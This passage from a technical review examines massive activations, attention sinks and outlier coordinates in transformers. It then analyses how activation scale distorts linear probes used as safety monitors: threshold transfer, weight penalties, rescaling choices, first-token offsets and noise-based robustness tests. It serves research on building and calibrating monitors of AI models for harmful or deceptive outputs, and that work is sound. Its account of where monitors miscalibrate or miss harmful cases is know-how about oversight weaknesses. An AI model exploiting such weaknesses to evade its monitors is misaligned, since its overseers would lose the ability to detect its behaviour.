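Shi and colleagues attribute the rise to a single layer, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that two MLPs contribute to it in Qwen2.5 7B. Shi and colleagues also report that massive activations reappear at the first token in the last two layers, but they don't explain why. This may reflect the cancelling updates, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues locate in the last two layers of Qwen3 8B.

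Experiments that removed parts of the emergence layer support only some of this account. When Shi and colleagues removed the RMSNorm step before the MLP, massive activations remained but were much smaller. When they removed the MLP, massive activations still appeared in the middle layers but then faded. That layer's MLP therefore seems necessary to sustain them, but other parts of the network can start them. The standard MLP design isn't essential, since all the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with other designs also developed very large values. The maximum was 3,818 with the standard MLP and 688 with a purely linear one, where it built up over several layers.

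### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. A model runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token, then uses the softmax function to convert the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head therefore has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful.

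Many attention heads concentrate their attention on tokens with massive activations. After normalization, these tokens have nearly the same vector in every text, with only a few large coordinates, so their keys are also nearly the same. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than other keys. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, and attention concentrates on the affected tokens from layer 3 onwards.

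Sink tokens also affect the tokens that attend to them. Sun, Chen and colleagues split each attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part from sink tokens and the part from all others. The sink part was almost the same for every receiving token and varied little between texts. Massive activations can thus add a nearly constant vector to an ordinary token's residual stream without making any of that token's own coordinates massive.

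Softmax can lead models to form attention sinks even without massive activations. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which the model must average all earlier tokens when a trigger appears and output zero otherwise. A version of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can do the same task without a sink.

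### Separating massive activations from sinks

Shi and colleagues regard attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that each can occur without the other. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

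| Design or training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra output RMSNorm, with attention inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate for each head, controlled by the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
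| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalizing the outputs cut the largest activation by 86% but barely changed the share of heads with sinks. DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, nearly eliminated extreme values but made sinks more common. Excluding early positions from the training loss made sinks much rarer but raised the largest activation tenfold. A model can therefore have extreme values with few sinks, or many sinks with almost no extreme values.

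A gate that lets a head reduce its own output removed most of the attention sinks and massive activations, which supports the idea that sinks are a substitute for switching a head off. The perplexities are all close to the baseline, so a model trained without massive activations can predict text about as well. Llama 2 collapsed when researchers deleted its massive activations because it had learned to rely on them.

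According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, another ICML 2026 paper, sinks limit how much information ordinary tokens exchange with each other, while massive activations limit how much the sink token exchanges with the rest. An attention head adds up value vectors from the tokens it attends to. The paper reports that removing the sink token's value vector can restore sinks even when massive activations are fully suppressed.

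### Removing outliers by design

If massive activations supply a constant that attention needs, a designer could provide it directly. Sun, Chen and colleagues added a learned key and value vector to each attention head in a small GPT-2 model. The model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Its largest values still grew with depth, but gradually, without the sudden jump.

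The same method worked less well in the 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3, where some patches with very large norms remained. Adding four spare tokens, called registers, removed these patches but not the coordinates that were large across all patches, so a fix for extreme tokens may leave extreme coordinates in place.

Masking extreme coordinates after training is riskier. Shi and colleagues masked part of the first token's attention input in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, from the emergence layer onwards. Masking the 10% of coordinates with the largest RMSNorm gains raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%. When they instead masked the coordinates with the largest values, accuracy on PIQA, which has two options per question, fell from 80% to 49%, about the level of guessing.

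Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether outliers arise because the residual stream both holds intermediate work and carries the final answer. His design splits these jobs between two streams. Sublayers can write to and erase from a scratch stream, but they can only add to a commitment stream, and by the end of training the model's predictions come from the commitment stream alone. If outliers were a by-product of combining the two jobs, the commitment stream should not need them.

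He trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. For each coordinate he averaged the magnitude over all tokens, then divided the largest average by the median one to get an outlier ratio. He also divided the top coordinate's magnitude at the first token by its average over all tokens. The results for the 290-million-parameter models were:

| Stream used for predictions | Outlier ratio | First-token concentration |
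|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard stream, with queries and keys normalized | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Commitment stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Commitment stream with a stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The commitment stream had a much lower outlier ratio than the standard stream, but its top coordinate was more concentrated at the first token. A penalty meant to make additions sparse increased that concentration. The pattern was similar in the 160-million-parameter models, where the outlier ratio was 34 in the standard stream and 13 in the commitment stream. Vemula concludes that a model rebuilds the outlier wherever it reads its answer from, which suggests that the outlier has a function.

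This is weak evidence about massive activations in the original sense. If a coordinate is 2,500 at the first of 1,000 tokens and 0.2 at the rest, its average is 2.7 and its first-token concentration is above 900. The standard model's value of 1.01 means the coordinate is about as large at the first token as elsewhere, as an outlier feature would be.

The model with normalized queries and keys is also evidence that models don't strictly need a first-token outlier. Its top coordinate was smaller at the first token than elsewhere, yet all four models had similar perplexities, between 55.4 and 57.7. Vemula trained each design only once, and the models are far smaller than those with the most extreme activations. The experiment still shows that a separate answer stream can reduce outliers without eliminating them, and that normalizing queries and keys achieves a similar reduction more simply.

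### Why particular coordinates stand out

Before the work on massive activations, researchers at Anthropic had asked why large values are concentrated in individual coordinates. Sublayers read from and write to the residual stream through weight matrices, so one could in principle rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the function the model computes. No coordinate should therefore be special, and a strong feature should normally be spread over many of them. Coordinates that do stand out are called privileged.

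*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. The number grew with depth, but the paper counted values above a fixed threshold of 6, and that count can rise simply because the whole vector gets longer. The paper therefore also measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavily a distribution depends on extreme values and doesn't change if every coordinate grows by the same factor. A vector with no privileged coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

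They then tested possible causes. Outliers persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike. Rotating a trained model barely changed its predictions, which is evidence against the idea that it uses particular coordinates to limit rounding errors. Models trained with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the sublayers performed as well as usual. Their residual streams had no privileged coordinates, but the vectors inside the sublayers still did.

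The remaining candidate cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so gives the existing coordinates a special role. Elhage and colleagues attributed the effect to Adam only tentatively. *From Attention to Activation* later proposed a modified version, OrthoAdam, to address this. Adam could explain why large values align with single coordinates, but not why massive activations occur at the first token. The later work on attention and MLPs gives a more specific account of that.

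### The tokens that a monitor reads

Outlier features matter more directly than massive activations for the tokens a monitor usually reads, which come from a user's request or the model's answer. In large enough models, *LLM.int8()* finds outliers in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) also concerns ordinary tokens, and links extreme coordinates in the last layer to predicting frequent words. Anthropic's kurtosis measurements average over many tokens, so they are not confined to the start of a text. The DINOv3 results cover all image patches but may not carry over to text.

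The emergence layer, the long plateau and the near-constant values mostly describe the first token, though the exceptions vary by model. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama 2 13B and GPT-2. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, these activations also occur at punctuation marks and some common words, such as "and" and "of". In Mixtral, most affected tokens came early in a long text. A probe that reads only the last token will therefore usually miss these activations, while one that averages over the whole text will include them unless its designer excludes those tokens.

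## How activation scale enters a linear probe's score

Suppose every activation at a layer becomes c times larger, where c is a positive constant. A probe that scored the old vectors with weights w can score the new ones with w/c:

(w/c)·(cx) + b = w·x + b

If all activations grow by the same factor and the probe's weights shrink by that factor, every example keeps its score. A linear probe can therefore separate harmful from harmless examples equally well at either scale. Uniform growth causes problems only through what the designer holds fixed as the activations grow, such as the weights, the threshold, the learning rate or the penalty on large weights.

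### Scores and thresholds

Take a probe whose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless examples, a mean of 1 for harmful ones and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The gap between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5√2, or about 0.71. The AUROC is the probability that this gap is positive:

AUROC = Φ(1 / (0.5√2)) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

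Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the probe stays the same and its constant b is zero, multiplying the activations by 8 gives means of 0 and 8 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Activations | Threshold | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| 8 times larger | 0.5 | 0.92 | 97% | 45% |
| 8 times larger | 4 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
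| 8 times smaller | 0.5 | 0.92 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Rescaling the activations doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. But with larger activations, the old threshold flags nearly half of harmless examples, and moving it to 4 restores the original performance. With activations 8 times smaller, the old threshold is six standard deviations above the mean score for harmful examples, so the monitor misses nearly every harmful example.

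The damage depends on where the threshold is. If the class means had been −0.5 and 0.5 and the threshold 0, the larger activations would not have changed any decisions, because multiplying a score by a positive number never changes its sign. They would still have distorted the probabilities, though. The sigmoid function turns a score of 1 into 0.73 and a score of 8 into 0.9997, so the probe would look far more certain on the same evidence.

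When activations grow by a factor of c, retraining a difference-of-means probe on them makes its raw scores grow by c² instead of c, because the weight vector also grows by c. If the direction is (2, 0, 0) and an example scores 1, multiplying the activations by 8 and retraining gives a direction of (16, 0, 0) and a score of 64. Dividing the direction by its length brings the growth back to c.

Operators normally train a probe and set its threshold on a single layer, so growth between layers does no harm by itself. It causes problems when operators apply one threshold to several layers or average their raw scores. In an average, a layer with scores 8 times larger has 8 times the influence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trains probes at six layers to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and passes each layer's score through a sigmoid before averaging, which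 limits how much any one layer can contribute.

Thresholds also transfer badly between kinds of text. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a difference-of-means probe for text that breaks written rules. The probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.73 on datasets held out from fitting the direction, but a threshold carried over from other domains gave false-positive rates of 77% to 94%, so they recommend setting a new threshold for each domain. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a milder case on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents. A threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. By the paper's calculation, chance alone would produce so many only about 0.2% of the time.

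These results don't show that scale was the cause, because a shift in the average score would have the same effect. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a direct check that works for either cause, which is to run the same detector and threshold on a new set of harmless examples and compare the false-positive rate with the intended one.

### The penalty on large weights

Let λ‖w‖² be the usual training penalty on the squared norm of the weights, where λ sets its strength. Suppose the activations are c times larger, and let v = cw. Since w·(cx) = v·x, the vector v gives the same scores on the original activations as w gives on the larger ones. In terms of v, the penalty is

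λ‖w‖² = λ‖v‖² / c²

Multiplying the activations by c = 8 has the same effect on training as making the penalty 64 times weaker. Raising λ by a factor of 64 restores the original probe exactly. Norms grew about 4.9 times between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL. If that growth were uniform, a fixed λ would penalize a layer-41 probe about 24 times less than a layer-5 probe.

Comparing layers with the same λ can therefore favour either early or late layers. Late probes may overfit if λ suits early layers, and early probes may underfit if it suits late ones.

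The penalty also affects which direction the probe learns. If it is very strong, the weights stay near zero and every predicted probability stays near one half. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the training gradient then points along the difference between the class means, so logistic regression learns nearly the same direction as a difference-of-means probe. As activations grow under a fixed λ, the penalty constrains logistic regression less, and the learned direction can move further from the difference of means.

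How much this matters in practice varies. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on 15,090 responses to detect claims that a source text doesn't support. Without a limit on the probe's flexibility, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Restricting the probe to 512 combinations of coordinates cut the gap to about 0.01, and tuning the penalty λ worked about equally well. However, *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports virtually identical performance with and without rescaling each coordinate. Tuning λ separately at every layer largely avoids the problem.

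The factor of c² applies only to an explicit penalty on ‖w‖². Hollinsworth and colleagues instead tested weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. They note that weight decay is not equivalent to an explicit penalty under adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Their best settings used no weight decay.

### Training speed

For a single training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for harmful examples and 0 for harmless ones. Inputs that are 8 times larger produce a gradient 8 times larger. The change in the weights is then multiplied by those larger inputs, so one step of plain gradient descent moves the score 64 times as far. A learning rate that works at an early layer can therefore make training unstable at a late one. Adam divides each step by the typical size of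 recent gradients, which largely removes the first factor of 8, but a step still moves the score about 8 times as far.

The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* may have the opposite problem, inputs that are too small. Hollinsworth and colleagues scale each layer so that a typical vector has length 1, which makes a typical coordinate 1/64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Across the four learning rates they tried, held-out loss fell from 0.620 at the lowest (0.0001) to 0.339 at the highest (0.005), and they expect that higher rates would have reduced it further. Scaling the vectors to an RMS of 1 would have made that model's inputs 64 times larger, with much the same effect as raising the learning rate. Incomplete training may therefore explain part of the gap between these probes and the paper's larger ones.

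Changing the learning rate can't correct for coordinates that have very different scales. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and another of 1, the loss can curve 10,000 times more sharply along the first. Steps small enough for the first coordinate then make very slow progress on the second. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) found that the variances of individual coordinates could differ substantially from layer to layer, and rescaled every coordinate to make comparisons between layers more reliable.

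### Four ways to rescale the input

In this table, h is an activation vector at one layer, and h_j is its coordinate j.

| Method | Input to the probe | What it removes | What it can lose or distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant per layer | h / κ | Differences in overall scale between layers | Nothing, but a few huge vectors can inflate κ |
| Centring plus a constant | (h − h̄) / κ̃ | The average vector and the overall scale | Nothing that a linear probe with a constant b could use |
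| Per-coordinate standardization | (h_j − μ_j) / σ_j | Differences in mean and spread between coordinates | Magnifies coordinates that barely vary |
| Per-token RMS normalization | h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε) | Each token's own length | Any information in the length; extreme coordinates shrink the rest |

Hollinsworth and colleagues use the first method for their linear probes. The constant κ is the square root of the mean squared norm over 512 training examples, calculated separately for each layer. Dividing by κ corrects for uniform growth but not for outlier features or differences between tokens. Massive activations can inflate κ. If 99 vectors have a norm of 30 and one has a norm of 3,000, κ is about 301, and the ordinary vectors are scaled to a norm of about 0.1 instead of 1. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* read a single token near the end of the transcript, where a massive activation is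 unlikely.

The paper's "axial" probe, a small transformer that reads many tokens and all six layers, uses the second method. It subtracts the layer's mean training activation h̄, then divides by κ̃, the root-mean-square norm of what remains. A linear probe doesn't need the subtraction, because its constant b can absorb any fixed offset, but centring also changes the scale. If every vector shares an offset of length 100 and differs from it by about 10, dividing by the overall norm shrinks those differences to about 0.1, while centring before dividing makes them about 1.

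Per-coordinate standardization subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both measured on the training data. Rathmayr and colleagues use it because the penalty applies equally to all weights, so a coordinate that varies widely can influence the score through a small, lightly penalized weight, whether or not it is useful. Without standardization, the effective penalty on an outlier feature with 60 times the usual standard deviation would be 3,600 times weaker. The deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also use standardized activations.

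Standardization gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same spread as an informative one, even if that variation is only noise. Massive activations can also inflate the standard deviation. If a coordinate is 2,500 at one token in a thousand and varies around 1 elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 79, so an ordinary change of 1 shrinks to 0.013. Standardization therefore suits outlier features better than massive activations.

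When the training data come from several models, a probe might also learn to recognize a model by the size of its activations instead of detecting the behaviour of interest. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) standardizes each model's hidden activations separately to remove this clue.

Per-token RMS normalization divides each vector by its own RMS, so it needs no stored averages. *Telling FIBS* uses it for its early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe, which normalizes each token's vector at each layer, joins the vectors from the six layers and then calculates statistics across tokens. The usual small constant ε, which prevents division by zero, is 0.000001.

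Normalizing each vector to length 1 can change which classes a linear probe can separate, because it divides each vector by its own length. If harmless vectors equal (1, 1) and harmful ones (3, 3), a threshold on either coordinate separates them, but normalization makes them identical. Normalization can also make inseparable classes separable. Suppose the harmful vectors are (1, 0) and (10, 0), and the harmless ones are (10, 10) and (10, −10). No straight line separates the classes, because (10, 0) lies halfway between the two harmless vectors. After normalization, both harmful vectors become (1, 0) and the harmless ones become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so a threshold on the first coordinate separates them.

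### Mapping a standardized direction back

A probe trained on standardized activations doesn't need a separate rescaling step once it is in use. If its weights are w_z and its constant is b_z, expanding the score gives equivalent values for the raw activations:

w_j = w_z,j / σ_j

b = b_z − Σ w_z,j μ_j / σ_j

Rathmayr and colleagues fold the standardization and their 512-component projection into a single weight vector in this way. Scoring a response then requires one weighted sum and takes less than half a millisecond, not counting the language model's computation.

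Converting a probe from standardized to raw activations leaves its scores unchanged, but its direction can look very different. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the standardized probe gives both a weight of 1. The raw weights are 0.1 and 10, so the raw direction points almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies. The activations have a standard deviation of about 0.14 along this direction, compared with about 7 along a typical random one.

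A probe can still detect a feature along a direction in which the activations vary little, but a researcher who removes that direction to test whether the model relies on it can be misled. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared the activations' variation along each probe direction with their variation along random directions. Most probe directions captured tens of times more variation, but for one pretrained model on a parity task (tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even), the average ratio was 1.0. Removing that direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, yet removing a larger set of directions that carried the same information eliminated nearly all of the model's performance. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction tests when the ratio is below 3.

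### One huge token in an average

For a linear probe, averaging the token vectors and then scoring the result is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores. If F is the first token's vector in a text of n tokens, the score is

s = w·F/n + w·(x₂ + … + x_n)/n + b

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama 3.1 8B also gives the first token nearly the same direction in every text, after only two layers and even without the special start-of-text marker. If all texts have the same length, the first token's contribution, w·F/n, is nearly constant, so b absorbs it and the ranking of the texts doesn't change.

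This term varies with text length. Suppose w has norm 1, F has norm 3,000, and the cosine between them is 0.01. Then w·F is 30, which adds 3 to the score of a 10-token text, 0.3 at 100 tokens and 0.03 at 1,000. In the earlier example the class means were 1 apart, so a shift of 3 would outweigh the difference between harmful and harmless texts.

Training can reduce the problem by making w closer to orthogonal to F. But the probe can also learn to use the shift as a signal of the text's length. In Rathmayr and colleagues' data, response length alone predicted unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.712 for question answering, but was close to chance for the other two tasks. A probe that relied on length would look useful on the first task and fail on the others. Their probe averages only over response tokens, so it excludes the text's first token.

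The start-of-text marker can also matter. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Mistral 7B's input, the share of attention heads with a sink at the first position fell from 87% to 2%. They did not test probes, but a monitor that averages over the whole text should use the same marker in training and deployment.

Cosine similarity has no constant term to absorb an offset. Consider two 100-token texts in which a first token of norm 3,000 adds the same vector, of length 30, to each average. Suppose the remaining parts of the two averages each have length 10 and are orthogonal to each other and to the offset. The cosine similarity of these remaining parts is 0, but that of the full averages is 30² / (30² + 10²), or 0.9. Subtracting the shared offset from both averages brings it back to 0.

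Researchers have measured this inflation of cosine similarity in real models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that, in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity was above 0.99 between the first tokens of different texts and 0.623 between tokens at other positions. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160m and found that the mean cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after it. Cosine comparisons of texts, or of probe inputs at different layers, should therefore use centred vectors.

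The simplest way to keep the first token from skewing a pooled average is to leave it out. Per-token RMS normalization also works if it is applied before averaging, as in the EFC probe, because the first token then counts no more than any other. Normalizing after averaging doesn't remove the first token's offset. If a monitor instead takes the maximum score over all tokens, a high first-token score sets the maximum for every text, while a low one has no effect.

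### Information in the length itself

Dividing each vector by its length is safe only if the length carries little information about what the probe is meant to detect. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Activation norms were measured at a layer three quarters of the way through both models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the standard deviation of the norms was 8% of the mean for the last prompt token, 12.5% for generated tokens and 140% for all prompt tokens together. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 7%, 11% and 479%. The high figures come largely from the first few positions of the prompt.

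They then trained three linear probes for each model and dataset: one on the raw vectors, one on the same vectors scaled to length 1, and one on the norm alone. The four datasets cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). The accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B were:

| Dataset | Llama, raw vector | Llama, unit length | Llama, norm only | Gemma, raw vector | Gemma, unit length | Gemma, norm only |
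|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| CivilComments | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling the activation vectors to unit length changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point. Average accuracy was 81.4% both with and without scaling. Probes given only the norm averaged 52%, close to chance, and the best reached 58%.

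Gemma is the most demanding test because the norm of its last prompt token varied by 53%. In the Llama and Qwen models it varied by only 6% to 9%, so there was little length information to lose at that token. Removing the norm still made almost no difference in Gemma, but Gemma's probes were much less accurate overall, so the result is less conclusive. A linear probe on the norm can also apply only a single cut-off, so it would miss a concept that made some vectors unusually long and others unusually short.

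Sadhu and colleagues reached the same conclusion for rule violations in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their score is the vector's norm multiplied by its cosine with the probe direction. The cosine alone worked equally well, and the norm alone performed near chance.

Activation length did matter when Aparin and Gaintseva steered the models by rotating activations towards a concept. At the strongest setting, perplexity averaged 152 times its normal level when the vectors kept their original length. Making them 20% longer cut this to 84 times, while scores on the target tasks rose by only 1.4 percentage points. A vector's length can therefore affect how well a model writes while giving a probe almost no information about the concept.

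None of these concepts is strategic deception, in which a model knowingly misleads someone to achieve a goal. TruthfulQA, for instance, concerns whether an answer is true, not whether the model believes it. The closest evidence on deception comes from the EFC probe, which discards the length of every token's activation. It separated honest from knowingly false statements in held-out FIBS data with an AUROC of 0.997. That task evidently doesn't require length, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test whether keeping it would help on harder cases.

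## Why noise tests make later layers look more robust

Probes at different layers of a model often have almost the same accuracy. To compare these layers, researchers sometimes add random noise to the activations and measure how much each probe tolerates. They usually add the same amount at every layer. Because later layers tend to have larger activations, the test favours them even when they separate the classes no better.

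### Critical noise

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trains a linear probe on clean activations from one layer, then adds noise to the activations of the test examples without retraining the probe. Each coordinate gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The layer's critical noise is the smallest σ among 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 that pushes accuracy below 60%, or 10 if none does.

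The test adds noise to stored activations that never pass through the rest of the model, so it measures only the probe's sensitivity. Most of the noise is also orthogonal to the probe's direction and doesn't affect its output. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, noise with σ = 1 per coordinate has a length of about 45, but its component along the probe's direction has a standard deviation of only 1. A probe can therefore stay accurate even when σ is several times the size of a typical activation coordinate.

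An earlier paper, *Walking Noise* (2022), used a similar threshold for each layer, based on the whole network's accuracy, and reported the effect of scale. In networks trained with noise, layers with adjustable weights could produce much larger activations, which made them notably more robust. Normalization cancelled this advantage.

### Why fixed noise favours large activations

If ε is the noise vector, a probe's noisy score is

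w·(x + ε) + b = (w·x + b) + w·ε

The last term has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. When activations are c times larger, weights of w/c keep the clean scores unchanged, but the same noise shifts the scores with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖/c.

Take the earlier example again, with class means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and let w have length 1. With the threshold halfway between the means, accuracy is

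Φ(0.5 / √(0.5² + σ²))

With activations 8 times larger and the threshold moved to 4, it is Φ(4 / √(4² + σ²)).

| Noise σ | Accuracy, original activations | Accuracy, 8 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 57% | 79% |
| 10 | 52% | 64% |

The two layers separate the classes equally well, but the second looks far more robust. Solving the formulas for 60% accuracy gives exact critical noise levels of 1.9 and 15.3, a ratio of 8. On the five-level grid, these would come out as 3 and 10, a ratio of 3.3, so a coarse grid with a ceiling can also hide part of the effect.

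Scaling the noise with the activations removes the bias. Noise of 8 on the larger activations cuts accuracy to 67%, the same as noise of 1 on the original activations.

### The OLMo-2 experiment

Reblitz-Richardson applied the test to OLMo-2 1B, an open 16-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The study used 37 of them, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes classified sentences as morally loaded or neutral, using 240 matched pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Each probe's input was the average activation over all tokens in a sentence.

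Accuracy levelled off by step 4,000, but critical noise kept changing. The first version of the paper gave these averages:

| Training step | Accuracy, all layers | Critical noise, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

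The paper took this as evidence that late layers stay robust while early ones become more brittle, a change accuracy alone does not reveal. It acknowledged that differences in activation scale might explain part of the pattern, but did not yet include a test with rescaled noise.

Reblitz-Richardson later ran that test. Activation RMS rose about eightfold with depth. With raw noise, the critical noise of late layers was 7.1 times that of early layers at step 36,000, and up to 14.7 times at earlier checkpoints. (The table gives a ratio of 5.6 for step 36,000, but the grid limits its late-layer value to 10.) When the noise was proportional to each layer's RMS, the ratio stayed near 2. Most of the apparent advantage of late layers therefore came from the size of their activations.

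Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports that a fresh review of the published results revealed the problem. Reblitz-Richardson describes the late layers as more fragile in this account, but the original figures show the opposite. With rescaled noise, the layers also failed to follow the expected order at 8 of the 37 checkpoints.

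Rescaling the noise also changed the comparison between checkpoints. With raw noise, average critical noise had appeared to fall from 18.3 to 4.7 after accuracy levelled off. With rescaled noise, it was nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0, and Reblitz-Richardson withdrew the claim of a decline. The two sets of figures imply that activations became several times smaller over that period, so the same raw noise did more damage.

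Repeating the raw test does not remove this problem. A second experiment used sentence pairs with the same verb in different contexts, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them. Across four random splits of the data, average critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000. The splits show that the decline doesn't depend on which sentences are in the test set, but all four use activations from the same checkpoints, so any change in scale affects them all.

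### Comparing fine-tuned models

Activation scale can also differ between models at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early OLMo-2 checkpoint separately on moral stories, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on non-moral text by Darwin. The probes' final peak accuracies were all between 74% and 75%, but average critical noise was 7.38 for the stories, 5.63 for the statements and 6.94 for Darwin. Activation scale later turned out to explain about two-thirds of the gap.

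The coarse grid makes these averages look more precise than they are. The paper counts 6, 10 and 7 fragile layers out of 16 in the three models. If every fragile layer scores 3, one grid step below the 10 that every other layer scores, the averages are exactly 7.38, 5.63 and 6.94. The averages therefore add little information to the count of fragile layers.

### The remaining factor of 2

Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining factor of 2 as a real difference in robustness, because dividing by the RMS corrects for the overall size of the activations but not for the shape of their distribution. The RMS averages over all directions and a probe uses only one, so activations in two layers with the same RMS can vary by very different amounts along the probe's direction.

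Scaling noise to a layer's RMS activation can remove the bias in favour of layers with large activations but introduce one against layers whose coordinates vary by very different amounts. Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates, all with mean zero, and one has a standard deviation of 70 while the others have a standard deviation of 1. The RMS is about 7, so the noise is seven times larger than the ordinary variation in 99 of the coordinates. If the probe relies on one of those 99, the layer looks fragile because of an outlier coordinate that the probe doesn't use.

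Unevenness differs between model families. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B, 32% in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3 7B. Removing that coordinate would lower the RMS around the mean by 36%, 18% and less than 1%. If OLMo-2 resembles OLMo-3, one outlier coordinate is unlikely to explain the factor of 2, but variation could still be concentrated in directions that combine many coordinates.

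*More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) reports a possible case of this bias in Gemma-4-12B, in a test of training gradients instead of probes. Noise scaled to each token's RMS disrupted the gradients on image prompts, while noise scaled to each coordinate's own value left them almost unchanged. The researchers suspect a few very large coordinates inflated the RMS, but they did not test this.

Whitening would correct for shape as well as size. It subtracts the mean activation μ and then rescales and mixes the coordinates so that every direction has a variance of 1:

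x̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Adding equal noise in every direction after whitening is the same as adding more noise to the original activations in the directions where they vary more. If the factor of 2 disappeared, the shape of the distribution would be a good explanation for it. If it remained, size and shape as measured by the covariance could not fully explain it.

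Reblitz-Richardson has not run this test, and it would be hard to run on these data. The 240 pairs contain only 480 sentences, too few to estimate the variation in every direction of a 2,048-dimensional space. A researcher would need more text or a simplified estimate of Σ.

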